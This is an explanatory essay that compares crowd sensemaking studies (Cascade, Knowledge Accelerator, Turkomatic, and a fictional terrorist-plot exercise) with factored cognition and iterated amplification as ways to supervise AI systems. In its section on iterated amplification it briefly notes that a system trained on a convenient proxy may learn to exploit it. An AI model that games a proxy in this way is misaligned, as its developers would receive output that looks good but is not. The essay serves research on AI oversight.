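# What crowd sensemaking shows about dividing thinking among workers who see only a part

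## What are crowd sensemaking and factored cognition, and why compare them?

In crowd sensemaking, many people, usually strangers paid a small fee per task over the internet, turn a mass of raw material into an organised account. Each person reads a small part, and software or a supervisor combines their work. Factored cognition is a proposal from AI safety research that people or machines can solve hard problems by splitting them into small tasks, each done by a worker who need not understand the whole problem. Crowd researchers have tried something close to this with real people and real documents, with mixed success, so their results may be evidence about whether the proposal can work.

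### Sorting a pile that nobody has read

In *Alloy* (2016), Chang, Kittur and Hahn collected 100 short passages from 18 web pages about how to get tomato plants to produce more tomatoes, and had two people sort them by hand. Both read every passage before they started sorting, and they settled on eight groups.

Now suppose that nobody reads the whole pile. Each worker gets a batch of eight passages, the most a worker saw at once in Cascade, an earlier crowd system for building taxonomies. One worker draws eight passages about light and sensibly looks for differences, separating grow lights from direct sunlight, and hours of light from distance to the lamp. Someone who had read all 100 passages would have put the eight under one heading. Another worker draws passages on eight different topics, such as light, watering, pruning and soil, looks for what they have in common, and writes "plant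 care", a category that would cover the whole pile. Chang and colleagues say that, in general, workers create categories that are too fine when the items in a batch are too similar, and too broad when the items are too different.

Neither worker was careless. Whether "grow lights" is a good category depends on the other 92 passages, which the worker never saw. Choosing batches at random helps only to a limited extent. If the eight true groups were of equal size, a random batch of eight passages would include passages from about five of them on average, with only one passage from each of about three of those five. A worker can't easily tell from one passage how broad a group should be.

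Pooling the workers' answers doesn't solve the problem. Two workers can invent the same category under different names, such as "sunlight" and "natural lighting". If a category's members are spread thinly across many batches, the category may never occur to anyone. Cascade's top-level categories at one point included "green" and "seafoam green", "blue" and "aqua", and "pastels", which covers several of the others. A rival system, Crowd Synthesis, had workers build on earlier workers' categories. This reduced duplicates, but the first few workers' mistakes carried over into everyone else's work. Chang and colleagues suspected that both systems had problems because they divided the data into small fixed pieces.

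### Sensemaking and its loop

Sorting is one part of sensemaking, which *The Cost Structure of Sensemaking* (Russell, Stefik and colleagues, 1993) defines as searching for a representation and then encoding data in it to answer the questions a task poses. In the tomato case, the representation is the list of eight groups, and encoding means putting each passage under one of them. People also switch representations partway through when a different one would take less work.

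Crowd researchers have borrowed their model of sensemaking from *The sensemaking process and leverage points for analyst technology* (Pirolli and Card, 2005), which describes how intelligence analysts work. *Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence* (Pirolli, 2006) applies the same idea to choosing a laptop or understanding a health problem before a medical decision. The model has two loops. In the foraging loop, the analyst looks for information, filters it, reads it and extracts what seems useful. In the sensemaking loop, the analyst builds a mental model of the situation and revises it until it fits the evidence as well as possible. Analysts work from data to theory and also from theory back to data, as when a half-formed hypothesis leads them to return to documents that had looked irrelevant.

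To give this work to a crowd, somebody has to divide the loop into steps. *CrowdIA* (Li, Luther and North, 2018), a system for solving fictional mysteries, uses five. Workers search and filter the documents, extract pieces of information, arrange them in a schema, build a case for a hypothesis, and tell the story. The steps form a pipeline, because the output of each is the input of the next. The hand-off is what one worker passes to another.

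The five steps follow the forward arrows in Pirolli and Card's diagram. The backward arrows represent returning to earlier steps, which is harder to assign to strangers, but there is some evidence that it matters. Before building the system, Li and colleagues had people do all five steps alone, with the option of revising afterwards. Everyone who worked on the difficult mystery needed to revise earlier steps.

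### Microtasks, slices and global context

A microtask is work that takes one person seconds or minutes. Amazon's Mechanical Turk is the best-known marketplace for microtasks. In *The Future of Crowd Work*, Kittur, Nickerson and colleagues (2013) described typical crowd work as small, independent and similar tasks, and proposed viewing such a market as a large distributed computer in which each worker is like a processor. On this view, crowd work raises the usual problems of distributed computing: how to divide the job, which processor gets which piece, and how data moves between processors.

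A slice is the part of the material that one worker sees. Global context is what the slice leaves out but the worker needs in order to judge it correctly. It has two components, the goal and the rest of the material, and supplying one does not supply the other. Li, Manns and colleagues (2019), in *Dropping the Baton?*, gave 325 crowd workers a fictional terrorist plot spread over 15 intelligence reports. Every worker knew the goal, because all of them saw the same statement giving the type of bomb, the date and hour, the names of four terrorists, and the question of where they would strike. But the reports contain phone calls between anonymous numbers, and other documents name the people who hold those numbers. A worker whose slice has only the call cannot know whose call it is. This is a cross-part dependency, which means that the right judgement about one part depends on what another part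 contains.

*CrowdIA* lists two main obstacles to crowdsourcing sensemaking. The first is that sensemaking needs a holistic view of the data, which is hard to keep when the data is cut into slices. The second is that the steps are so entangled in an expert's head that they are hard to write down as a workflow.

### Factored cognition

Factored cognition is designed for workers who do not see the whole problem. *Factored Cognition*, a project page from Ought, the non-profit that presented the idea in 2018, describes the aim as solving difficult problems with "small and mostly context-free contributions" from agents who "don't know the big picture".

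The page explains this with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes at a computer to answer a question, and during that time you can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy is as capable and motivated as you are and has 15 minutes of its own, but the copies run so fast that their answers come back at once. You could answer many more questions this way than you could alone. If every copy also has 100 assistants, the two levels make 10,100 assistants and roughly 2,500 hours of thinking, though nobody has thought for longer than 15 minutes.

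In the 2018 design, each question opens a workspace for one person. That person can answer it, make notes, or ask sub-questions, each of which opens a workspace for somebody else. Only questions and answers pass between workspaces. If a text is too long to quote, the person sends a pointer to it, which the next person can open and look into a little at a time. This works only if the sub-tasks are self-contained, meaning that a person can solve each one without knowing the larger task.

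The factored cognition hypothesis is that a large enough tree of such tasks can match, and perhaps exceed, what one person achieves by thinking for a long time, on nearly every task that matters. Its proponents treated this as an open question and named hard cases, such as a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook. A reader who gets that far has spent weeks learning concepts, many of them hard to put into words. Strangers working one after another for 15 minutes each would have to write all of those concepts down.

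### HCH

The idealised version of such a tree is called HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Pace recounts in *Humans Consulting HCH* that the researcher Paul Christiano defined it using a person named Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, without end.

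A tree of three questions shows how factored cognition works. Suppose a librarian is asked, "Can the library afford to open on Sundays next year?" The librarian asks one copy, "What would a year of Sunday opening cost?" and another, "How much of next year's budget is still uncommitted?" The first adds up wages and heating and answers £40,000. The second goes through the budget and answers £55,000. The librarian compares the figures and answers yes. Either copy could have split its question further and passed the parts to other copies.

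The same tree can also produce a wrong answer. Say that £30,000 of the uncommitted money is a grant whose terms exclude weekend staffing. The copy with the budget isn't told that the question is about Sundays, so nothing prompts it to mention the terms. The copy with the wage costs isn't given the budget. The final answer is wrong even though both sub-answers are correct, because only £25,000 is available for a £40,000 expense. A third sub-question about conditions on the money would have caught the problem, but to ask it, the librarian would have had to suspect that the money came with conditions.

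### Iterated amplification

No one can run HCH because its tree is infinite. Its practical relative, iterated amplification, trains an AI system on tasks too big for a person to perform or judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. Developers have no good training signal for such tasks, and if they train on a convenient proxy, the system may learn to exploit it.

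*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) has a compact definition. Let M be a model and H a human. Amp(M) is the procedure in which H answers a question with access to M. Imitative amplification then trains M to imitate Amp(M), over and over:

M₁ imitates Amp(M₀), M₂ imitates Amp(M₁), M₃ imitates Amp(M₂), …

In the version that Christiano and colleagues built, H receives a question and poses a fixed number of sub-questions, the current model answers each, and H composes a final answer. A second model learns to predict H's choices so that it can take H's place and generate far more examples than a person could. The main model then trains on the resulting pairs of questions and answers. At first its answers are random, so H can answer only questions that need no help, and the model learns to copy those answers. H can then use the model's answers to easy questions to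 answer slightly harder ones, and the process repeats. If all goes well, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H.

That paper directly discusses material too large for one person. Its example is a hundred-page design document and the question of what the largest risks are in carrying out the design. H would look only at small parts of the document. The hope is that H can split the question into pieces that depend on less and less of the text, down to questions about isolated facts. Crowd researchers face the same problem with a pile of passages. If some judgements about the design depend on how page 12 bears on page 80, somebody in the tree has to think to ask about both pages together.

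Training discards the tree, so the trained model may learn to treat a problem as a whole instead of dividing it as the tree did. Christiano and colleagues count this as an advantage, since solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than solving them together. But the model still learns from the tree's answers, so the tree's systematic mistakes would end up in the training data.

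Their experiments used five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, and a hand-written program split the questions in place of a human. The method worked, and it needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary supervised training needed tens of millions of answers. The paper openly states that these results don't show whether people can decompose real tasks, which is the crucial assumption. Crowd studies bear on that assumption because people in them had to work on real texts in pieces.

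### Producing research and checking it

In factored cognition, a tree of workers can produce something, such as an answer, a taxonomy or a piece of research, or evaluate something that already exists. Evidence about one use may not transfer to the other. Iterated amplification relies on production when the model M learns to imitate Amp(M), the human and helpers. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* describes a version that adds evaluation by having Amp(M) inspect M from time to time as M changes.

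Ought (2020) tried factored evaluation, in which many people each make a small check and a rule combines the results. An expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with a small tree of subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations meant to undermine it. Each judge saw a single step of the tree and estimated how likely it was to hold. The claim passed only if every step passed.

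Evaluation seems easier in one respect, because the argument is already divided into pieces and the judges don't have to divide it themselves. But whoever made the argument also chose how to divide it, and a flaw in how the pieces fit together may not be visible in any single piece. People who want to supervise AI systems have reason to care about both uses. The 2022 tutorial version of Ought's *Factored Cognition* recommends splitting up the work of language models partly because explicit steps are easier to supervise.

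### Three readings of crowd failure

Crowds have sometimes done well. In their review of earlier work, Li and colleagues report accuracy often around 60% and sometimes above 90%, and Cascade's taxonomies reached 80 to 90% of expert quality. But Li and colleagues also observe that most crowd sensemaking systems still need experts to step in, because errors and bottlenecks would otherwise spoil the output. This need for experts has at least three possible explanations, with quite different consequences for factored cognition.

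Bad workers and bad interfaces may be the explanation. Kittur and colleagues cite estimates that 30% or more of submissions on Mechanical Turk may be of low quality, in a market where average pay was reportedly about $2 an hour. Some workers do as little as they can get away with. Requesters are also to blame, since many write unclear instructions, and one worker in the survey complained that "too often the job itself is badly designed". If these problems are the main cause, the crowd results are a warning about cheap labour and hardly count against factored cognition. Capable, willing people with clear tasks should then do well on the same slices of work, a prediction that Ought's Relay experiment with programming puzzles bears on.

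The work may instead need an integrator, a person or AI agent that sees enough of the whole to judge how the parts fit together. The example of the tomato sorters suggests this, as does the help that crowds have often received. Li and colleagues note that Cascade's researchers broke long answers from the website Quora into smaller items before any worker saw them, and that other systems relied on experts to guide the work in progress. If so, better workers would still produce "seafoam green" next to "green" until somebody looked at the full list. That would be a serious problem for factored cognition, because if one node of the tree must grasp the whole, the tree can handle only as much material as that node can take in, unless summaries from below can replace the material itself.

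The last possibility is that crowds are a poor analogy. The helpers in Ought's thought experiment are as able and as motivated as the person who consults them, and there can be exponentially many of them. They can also decide how to split a question, whereas most crowd workers get a fixed task from a designer who is no longer involved. Failures under the crowd's conditions might then be very weak evidence about the tree of helpers, although people dispute whether HCH differs from a crowd in the ways that matter.

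More than one of these can be true at once, and they are hard to tell apart from the output alone. A worker who writes "plant care" over eight unrelated passages may be in a hurry, may have misread the instructions, or may have done as well as anyone could with those passages. Li and colleagues found in 2019 that little research had looked into why workers make mistakes even when they try in good faith.

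## Where crowds produced a coherent whole, who or what held it together?

If a crowd can't organise a body of material without an integrator, any crowd that succeeded must have had one. Three systems are good tests of this claim. Cascade and Knowledge Accelerator were attempts to do without any person who grasped the whole. Turkomatic let workers plan the job themselves, and was tested both with and without the customer stepping in.

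### How Cascade builds a taxonomy

Chilton, Little and colleagues, in *Cascade* (2013), start from a list of short texts and a phrase naming the topic, such as "Travel Advice", and end with a tree of labelled categories. Workers spend about 20 seconds on a task, and none of them needs to know the collection or the taxonomy. There are only three kinds of task:

- Generate: a worker sees eight items and suggests a category for each, with the option of skipping up to two.
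- SelectBest: a worker sees one item with up to five suggested categories and picks the best, or none.
- Categorize: a worker sees one item with up to seven categories and votes on whether the item fits each of them.

The software begins with 32 items. Five workers suggest categories for each item, five more vote on the suggestions, and any suggestion with at least two votes survives. That leaves about 48 categories. Workers then check every item against every surviving category, which takes most of the labour. With five workers per judgement and seven categories per task, this step requires about 1,100 tasks.

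These votes depended on which other categories were on the screen, because workers liked to tick at least one even when none fitted well. So in a further round, workers see the item with only the categories that got two or more votes. A category needs four votes out of five to pass.

The result is a large table, with items down the side, categories along the top, and a tick wherever a category passed. A program builds the taxonomy from the ticks alone, in a step called global structure inference. It drops any category with fewer than two items. For the rest, what matters is the share of one category's items that also belong to another:

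overlap(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A|

Suppose "air travel" has 20 tips, "flying" has 19, and 17 tips are in both. The shared tips make up 85% of "air travel" and 89% of "flying". Both exceed the 75% threshold, so the program treats the two as duplicates and deletes "flying", the smaller one. Now suppose "layovers" has eight tips, and seven of them are also in "air travel". Those seven make up 88% of "layovers" but only 35% of "air travel", so the program puts "layovers" under "air travel".

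Cascade doesn't require anyone to compare categories with each other. Workers did this in an early prototype, and they were wildly inconsistent. Some thought "air travel" meant the same as "flying", and others thought it was broader. Whether two categories are the same is a cross-part dependency, because it depends on every item in either one. Cascade replaces that comparison with many questions about one item at a time, which makes it a very good example of factored cognition. The drawback is that the cost grows faster than the number of items.

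### How good the taxonomies were

Chilton and colleagues paid four information architects to organise the same three collections, which held 22, 67 and 100 tips from Quora. On average, 50% of Cascade's categories matched a category from at least one architect, and 55% of an architect's categories matched one from at least one other architect. Cascade's agreement with the experts was therefore 91% as high as their agreement with each other. The paper's claim that Cascade achieves 80 to 90% of expert quality rests partly on this figure.

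That figure seems somewhat high. A Cascade category could match one in any of four expert taxonomies, while an expert's category could match one in only three. The smallest collection, where experts shared only 32% of their categories, also raises the average a lot. On the two larger collections, experts shared 70% and 64%, compared with 50% and 53% for Cascade, so the ratio falls to about 71% and 83%. Chilton and colleagues also judged the matches themselves. Still, Chang and colleagues got a similar result when they ran a simplified version of Cascade on four collections of their own. Half of its categories appeared in a list that two people had made after reading everything.

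The structure also had faults, an average of 18.5 per 100 categories, again by the designers' own count. Some were duplicates that the program missed, such as "tips to edit better" and "how to edit better". Others came from the overlap rule, which put "commitment" under "prioritizing" because more than three quarters of the tips about commitment were also about prioritizing, a mistake that anybody reading the two labels would have noticed. Chilton and colleagues suggest that people could check the finished taxonomy for obvious errors. That would mean adding an integrator at the end, but the job would be fairly small, since the largest taxonomy had 51 categories.

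### What Cascade's designers had learned

Chilton and colleagues tried several other tasks that failed before they arrived at these three. In one, each worker saw the whole taxonomy so far and could improve it in any way. This worked badly because once there were 50 categories to read, a worker could hardly contribute anything in a short task, and people couldn't tell what most needed doing. Showing workers the whole may therefore not help if they have only a minute or two to use it.

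In another version, workers saw eight to ten items and had to name categories that fit at least two of them. They came up with "good tips" and "advice". They did better when a category had to fit only one item, because they could draw on what they already knew. A worker who sees one tip about airport security can guess that a list of travel advice will contain others.

So some knowledge of the whole came from the workers' general knowledge. The designers understood taxonomies and which questions strangers answer consistently, but they didn't need to know anything about travel.

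The software also has a rule for when to stop. It repeats the process for any item that isn't yet in a category of fewer than 20 items. With the travel tips, the first round produced only seven categories and left 66 of the remaining 68 tips poorly sorted. The second round brought the total to 51 categories and placed every tip. A person would have judged the first result too coarse, and the software detected the same problem by counting.

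### Knowledge Accelerator, from question to article

A taxonomy is a fairly simple whole, but Knowledge Accelerator, which Nathan Hahn, Joseph Chang, Ji Eun Kim and Aniket Kittur presented in 2016, uses material from the web to produce an article that answers a question. According to their abstract, which appears in Neuroscience News' *Crowd Augmented Cognition*, the big picture emerges from small contributions by individuals, each of whom "sees only a part of the whole". Spice (2016) goes a little further in the university's announcement, *Big Thinking in Small Pieces*, with a headline saying that only the computer sees the big picture.

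The work runs in four stages. Workers look for web pages that answer the question. Others highlight useful passages, or clips, on the best of those pages. A system called Alloy sorts the clips into topics. Finally, workers write up the topics by vote-then-edit, in which a worker chooses the best existing draft and improves it. Each task cost at most $1, according to *The Knowledge Accelerator*, a student's summary of the paper (Banerjee, 2020). Spice puts the cost of an article at about $100, so each article probably took a hundred tasks or more.

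The claim about the big picture depends on the sorting stage. Each of ten workers starts with four random clips and swaps any that seem too alike, until all four seem to belong to different topics. The worker then highlights keywords in each clip, and the software uses them to search the entire collection. The worker marks each of the top nine results as similar to or different from the original clip.

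A program uses these marks to estimate, for every pair of clips, the probability that they belong together. It then merges clips into groups, starting with the most similar, and stops when no two groups pass a similarity threshold of 0.5. A collection of 100 clips contains 4,950 pairs, and nobody looks at them all. Up to this point, it's roughly fair to say that only the program works with the whole collection.

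Ten more workers then sort the clips that the program could not place with confidence, after each has reviewed and named the existing groups. For the two largest collections in their tests, Chang and colleagues also had five workers look through the groups and merge duplicates. If there are too many groups for one task, workers first merge separate subsets, and the process repeats until one person can view the whole list. (Context trees, another crowd method, similarly have workers combine summaries of summaries.) Chang and colleagues assume that one person should be able to manage the final list, since otherwise it would be of little use to a reader.

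These workers haven't read all the clips, but they act as integrators because they have seen every main topic in the collection and judge how the topics fit together. Several workers do this independently, whereas an ordinary editor would do it alone, and a merge goes through only if more than half of the workers make it.

### Does the view of the topics matter?

An experiment by Chang and colleagues gives some idea. On four collections, they compared ten workers in the searching stage followed by ten in the clean-up stage with twenty workers in the searching stage alone. They scored each result by normalised mutual information, which measures how much one grouping reveals about another:

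NMI(Ω, C) = I(Ω; C) / ½[H(Ω) + H(C)]

Here Ω is the system's grouping and C is the grouping by people who had read everything. I is the information the two groupings share, and H is a grouping's entropy, which is higher when it has many groups of similar size. A score of 1 means the groupings are identical, and 0 means knowing one doesn't help in guessing the other.

| Collection | Searching and clean-up | Searching only | Two human raters with each other |
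|---|---|---|---|
| Unclogging a bathtub drain | 0.759 | 0.550 | 0.734 |
| Growing more tomatoes | 0.687 | 0.467 | 0.693 |
| What a planet needs for life | 0.468 | 0.425 | 0.477 |
| Day trips from Barcelona | 0.727 | 0.633 | 0.750 |

With the same number of workers at the same pay, the version with a clean-up stage did better every time, and it matched the human grouping about as closely as the two raters had matched each other. This doesn't isolate the effect of seeing all the topics, because the clean-up workers also placed the difficult clips by hand, which alone would have raised the score.

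It is clearer that no particular worker held the whole together. Chang and colleagues ran the full process eleven times on each of two collections, with different workers each time. The results resembled one another more closely (0.82 and 0.78) than the two human raters' groupings did (0.73 and 0.69). If success had depended on one unusually perceptive worker, the runs should have varied more. The procedure seems to give almost any worker enough of a view to do the job.

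### How good the articles were

The team tried Knowledge Accelerator on 11 questions, such as how to fix a PlayStation 3 that shows a solid yellow light. Spice reports that paid reviewers rated the articles significantly higher than comparison web pages, some of them by well-known experts. The comparison pages included the top five Google results and pages that had been cited more than three times as sources. Travel was the exception, which Kittur put down to the strength of commercial travel sites. Campus Technology's *Research Project Mixes Humans and Machines for Better Crowdsourcing* (2016) says the project used Mechanical Turk throughout, so the reviewers may have been crowd workers too.

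These results are impressive for people earning at most a dollar a task. They are weaker evidence about coherence, because an article that draws on many pages will usually cover more than any single page, and reviewers may have been rewarding coverage.

The questions were also fairly well suited to a system that works topic by topic. Most advice about plungers is true whatever the section on drain cleaner contains. But a person who pours in a chemical cleaner and then uses a plunger may get splashed with caustic liquid. The worker writing about plungers would probably include that warning only if it appeared in the clips about plungers. If it didn't, both sections could be accurate and well written, and the article could still get somebody hurt. In *The Knowledge Accelerator*, another student's commentary, Chen (2020) doubts that vote-then-edit can ensure quality when no reviewer checks the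 final answer. A high average rating wouldn't settle that doubt, because a reviewer who doesn't know about the hazard won't notice that the warning is missing.

### Turkomatic and workers who plan

Unlike workers in Cascade and Knowledge Accelerator, workers in Turkomatic had a say in how to divide the job (Kulkarni, Can and Hartmann, *Collaboratively Crowdsourcing Workflows with Turkomatic*, 2012). The requester, the customer who posts the job, describes it in ordinary language. Workers break it into simpler tasks, break those down again where necessary, and solve the pieces. Other workers then combine the solutions. The requester can watch the plan take shape, change tasks or answers, and ask for another attempt at any piece.

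The crowd's planning was only partly successful on its own, and quality improved substantially when the requester intervened in the planning and the work.

This is the closest of the three systems to Ought's design. The objection that crowd workers only follow somebody else's plan doesn't apply to it, though the workers were still strangers on a cheap labour market.

Turkomatic's requesters contributed in several ways at once, so we can't conclude that the system needed an integrator or that the requester served as one. A requester who rewrites a vague instruction is supplying the goal. One who notices that two workers are doing the same piece is using a view of the whole. One who throws out a lazy answer is doing quality control, which a stranger could do after seeing only that answer. To find out which of these helped, someone would have to give different requesters different powers, for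 instance by letting some clarify the goal at the start but not intervene afterward.

### What was settled before the work began

The designers of all three systems made important decisions in advance, though not the same ones.

| | Cascade | Knowledge Accelerator | Turkomatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split of the inputs | Researchers cut long answers into single tips; software deals them out | Workers cut clips from web pages; software deals them out and searches them | Workers decide |
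| Output format | A tree of labelled categories | An article organised by topic | Whatever the requester describes |
| Order of steps | Fixed, with repeats for poorly sorted items | Fixed stages, with topics that depend on what workers find | A general cycle of dividing, solving and combining |
| Stopping rule | Every item has a category with fewer than 20 items | A set number of workers per sorting stage and a similarity threshold | Workers stop dividing when a piece looks simple enough |

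Cutting up the inputs by hand probably matters least, since Chilton and colleagues had previously given that step to a crowd and describe it as straightforward. The output format matters more. If everyone knows the result will be a tree of categories, nobody has to ask what kind of account would suit the material, which is often the hardest part of sensemaking. Knowledge Accelerator fixes less of the format in advance, because its topics come from the clips. Kittur told Spice that real work doesn't mean picking "an arbitrary structure" and filling in the blanks. Even so, the system can't detect halfway through that the question was bad, or that a timeline would be more useful than a list of topics.

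Of the three systems, Turkomatic is the one whose designers decided the least in advance, and the one where intervention by a person with an overview is known to have made a substantial difference. Three systems with different tasks and measures of quality can't establish a trend, but it would make sense if someone had to decide more during the work when designers had decided less beforehand.

### Can a procedure be the integrator?

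Cascade's program counts shared items without judging whether the parts fit, so strictly it isn't an integrator. The case of "commitment" and "prioritizing" shows that the count can be a poor guide to fit, though in a taxonomy it is usually a good one. Choosing that proxy took judgement, which the designers exercised before any travel tips arrived. A sceptic about factored cognition could say that Cascade still had integrators, because the designers did the integrating ahead of time, in general form, and the crowd filled in the details.

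A defender of factored cognition can welcome all of that, because the goal is a procedure that somebody works out once and that strangers can then apply to new material without understanding the whole. Cascade ran with the same default settings on tips about editing, side projects and travel. Christiano and colleagues used a hand-written program to split questions in their own experiments, so they plainly consider a designed procedure legitimate. The workflow can even be reused without the human workers, as *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) adapts crowd methods, including Cascade, to language models.

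The defender seems to be right about taxonomies, since Cascade produces decent ones without anyone involved in a run needing to understand the collection. But Cascade makes only taxonomies, and the factored cognition hypothesis covers nearly every task that matters. Every new kind of task needs either a new designer or workers who can invent the procedure themselves, which Turkomatic's workers managed only in part.

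Some crowd researchers have moved away from fixed procedures for this reason. Bernstein (2017) argued in a set of slides that organisations have to keep reconfiguring themselves as they work and that algorithmic models of crowd work hadn't allowed for this. He turned to teams with defined roles and expertise. Luther, Hahn and colleagues found in *Crowdlines* (2015) that workers combined sources faster and better with an interface that gave them plenty of context and little structure.

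The designers could tell that their procedures worked because one person could take in a whole collection and compare it with what the crowd had produced. Cascade's test collections had at most 200 items, and an expert needed between one and three hours to organise one of the three that were evaluated. Alloy's collections were no larger. Iterated amplification is meant for tasks that no person can judge directly, where it would be much harder to notice that a procedure had produced the equivalent of "good tips".

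One answer is to test a procedure on small problems and then trust it on large ones. This is reasonable for sorting, because Chang and colleagues expect the number of categories to grow much more slowly than the number of items, so the final list should stay short enough for a person to check. It is riskier for something like the fictional terrorist plot, with its anonymous phone numbers, because 15 reports make 105 pairs in which one report might explain the other, and 150 reports make 11,175. The larger problem may also involve kinds of connections that never came up in the small test, so the designer won't have written a task for finding them.

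## Does showing workers more of the material repair their output?

Researchers have tried giving workers larger slices of a terrorist plot, a short story, a film and a pair of psychology syllabuses. This usually helped, but workers also made mistakes that they couldn't have made with less material. With the terrorist plot, they didn't find the answer at any slice size.

### Fifteen reports and one target

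Li and colleagues adapted their fictional plot from a training exercise for intelligence analysts. In it, terrorists plan to bomb the New York Stock Exchange, and the crowd has to name the target. Ten of the 15 reports contain evidence about the attack, along with plenty of irrelevant detail. The other five describe similar activities by other people and are meant to mislead. Most reports are about 400 words long.

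In step 1, three workers rate each report's relevance from 0 to 100, and the software keeps the report if at least two of them rate it above 50. In step 2, one worker extracts the important facts from these reports, as short sentences about who did what, where and when, and a second worker corrects the list. In step 3, three workers tag each fact with any place that could be the target and with the known facts it bears on, such as the type of bomb. The software then gathers the facts about each place into a profile. In step 4, workers judge which place is the most likely target. In step 5, one worker writes the argument for that place and another revises it.

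Li and colleagues ran this pipeline three times on the crowd's own output, once with one item per slice, once with three, and once with everything in a single slice. In a fourth run, with one item per slice, they gave workers at each step correct input they had prepared from the exercise's answer sheet, so no worker had to build on another's mistakes.

No run on crowd-made input found the stock exchange.

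| | One item per slice | Three items per slice | Everything in one slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: relevant reports kept (of 10) | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Step 1: irrelevant reports kept (of 5) | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Step 1: workers | 45 | 15 | 3 |
| Step 2: facts extracted | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Step 2: relevant reports ignored | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Step 2: workers | 18 | 8 | 2 |
| Final answer | The terrorists' flat in Queens | New York State | Springfield, Virginia |

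### The man with two names

Workers who saw one report at a time rejected the only report about the stock exchange. In both runs where workers saw more reports at a time, they kept it in step 1, probably because of an alias.

Joed Shearper is one of the four terrorists whose names every worker had. Under the alias Devon Citopper, he works for a vending machine company and has a vendor's ID for the stock exchange. Even a careful worker who reads only the report about Citopper's job would have reason to reject it as irrelevant, because the link between the two names is in a different report.

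Of the three relevant reports that these workers rejected, two referred to terrorists only by their aliases. The third named a terrorist outright, so workers didn't need to see more of the material to recognize its relevance, but two of the three who rated it didn't mention the name in their explanations.

Even when the stock exchange report got through step 1, nobody in step 2 extracted a fact about the stock exchange at any slice size. This may be partly because step 1 passes on a list of reports without the workers' reasons for keeping them. If somebody in step 1 worked out who Devon Citopper was, the next worker had to work it out again, and then realise that the alias was worth writing down. The connection could be lost in step 3 as well as in the first two steps, because workers who saw one fact at a time there tagged the facts about aliases as containing no relevant evidence.

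### How much better was the filtering?

In step 1, workers who saw one report at a time made the right decision on ten of the 15 reports, the same number they would have got right by keeping everything. The number rose to 13 with three reports per slice and fell back to 11 with all 15.

The result for the largest slice is even weaker than it looks. Three workers rated all 15 reports, and two of them gave a low-effort explanation for every one. Only one report was rejected, so it is hard to tell how much of the perfect score on relevant reports came from seeing connections and how much from accepting nearly everything.

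The figures for slices of three are also inconsistent. Nine relevant reports and one irrelevant report make ten, but Li and colleagues' account of step 2 has workers dealing with 12 reports, three of them irrelevant. (It also puts the 12 reports in three slices, although hiring eight workers at two per slice would make four.) Twelve is probably right, because Li and colleagues also write that workers with more context kept more of the irrelevant reports. That fits counts of two, three and four irrelevant reports, but not two, one and four. If 12 is right, workers with slices of three made 11 correct decisions, the same as workers who saw everything.

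Even on the less favourable count, workers with bigger slices found more of the relevant reports, but they also saw links that weren't there. One worker connected a phone call from the Netherlands with Dutch passports in another report. The call did involve the terrorists, but the passports were part of a different crime. A worker with only one of those reports couldn't have made this mistake.

### Extracting the facts

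In step 2, bigger slices seem to have made the workers' output worse. The number of facts fell from 16 to seven, and the two workers who saw everything ignored half of the relevant reports. Li and colleagues conclude that the extra context overwhelmed people. This is plausible, since the first of the two had to read 14 reports, or well over 5,000 words.

But the number of workers fell too. With one report per slice, nine pairs of workers produced 16 facts, fewer than two per pair. With all the reports in one slice, a single pair produced seven, so each pair did more when it had more to read. A fairer test would have given all the reports to each of nine pairs and pooled their lists.

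Workers also seem to have done about as much as the form required. Li and colleagues repeated the step with 38 new workers and one report per slice, but required at least two facts. Most workers supplied two, and overall quality didn't improve. So asking for more facts from workers who see one report at a time isn't an easy alternative to giving them bigger slices.

At least one worker used the extra context well. This person had three reports to read and identified the people on the mysterious calls by matching the addresses behind some phone numbers with information about where the owners worked, which nobody with one report could have done.

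### Choosing the target

Seeing more helped workers in step 4, but they couldn't choose the right answer because none of the three runs had produced a profile of the stock exchange. Workers with several profiles compared them sensibly, and none gave a low-effort explanation. One chose Springfield by elimination, after noting that two other places had no direct relation to the terrorists and that a third seemed to be somebody's home.

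Li and colleagues had nevertheless ranked Springfield the worst of the five candidates. The workers with the biggest slices of the material reasoned better than those who chose the flat in Queens, but their answer was further from the correct one.

### What correct input changed

The final report was much more complete when workers received correct input. Li and colleagues listed six key facts that it should contain, such as the explosives in the carpet shop and the alias that gives Shearper access to the stock exchange. Workers who received a correct profile included all six, while those who received the crowd's profile from the run with one item per slice included one.

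Four more pairs of workers then repeated the writing step with each kind of input. Every report written from correct input was complete and coherent, but three of the four written from crowd-made input repeated an earlier worker's mistaken claim that Cedric Whappadder was going to pick up a carpet, when he actually owns the carpet shop.

Li and colleagues take this as a sign that a pipeline can work if each step improves. These workers did write a good report when they had good material, which counts against the view that they were simply incapable. But the correct profile already named the stock exchange and set out the evidence for it. The people who prepared it had the whole collection and the answer sheet. They had done the integrator's job, and the crowd only had to write up the result.

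Correct input didn't prevent mistakes in the earlier steps. One worker in step 4 rated the stock exchange as irrelevant because the profile didn't mention it often. In step 2, workers with all ten relevant reports extracted fewer of the expected facts than workers with the crowd's flawed selection. The correct input is very unlikely to have caused this, and the difference suggests how much results can vary between groups of workers.

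### Errors that start in one place and end in another

Li and colleagues sorted the workers' own mistakes into five types. Only insufficient context is plainly a matter of how much a worker sees.

| Type of error | Example | Would a bigger slice help? |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient context | Rejecting a report that gives only a terrorist's alias | Yes, if it includes the report that explains the alias |
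| Misinterpretation | Turning the owner of the carpet shop into a customer | Rarely |
| Inattention to background knowledge | Naming the carpet shop as the target, although the explosives leave it four days before the attack | No |
| Failing the task goal | Rejecting a report about how the attack was funded because it doesn't give the location | No |
| Low effort | Writing "goode" as an explanation | No, and it may encourage more of them |

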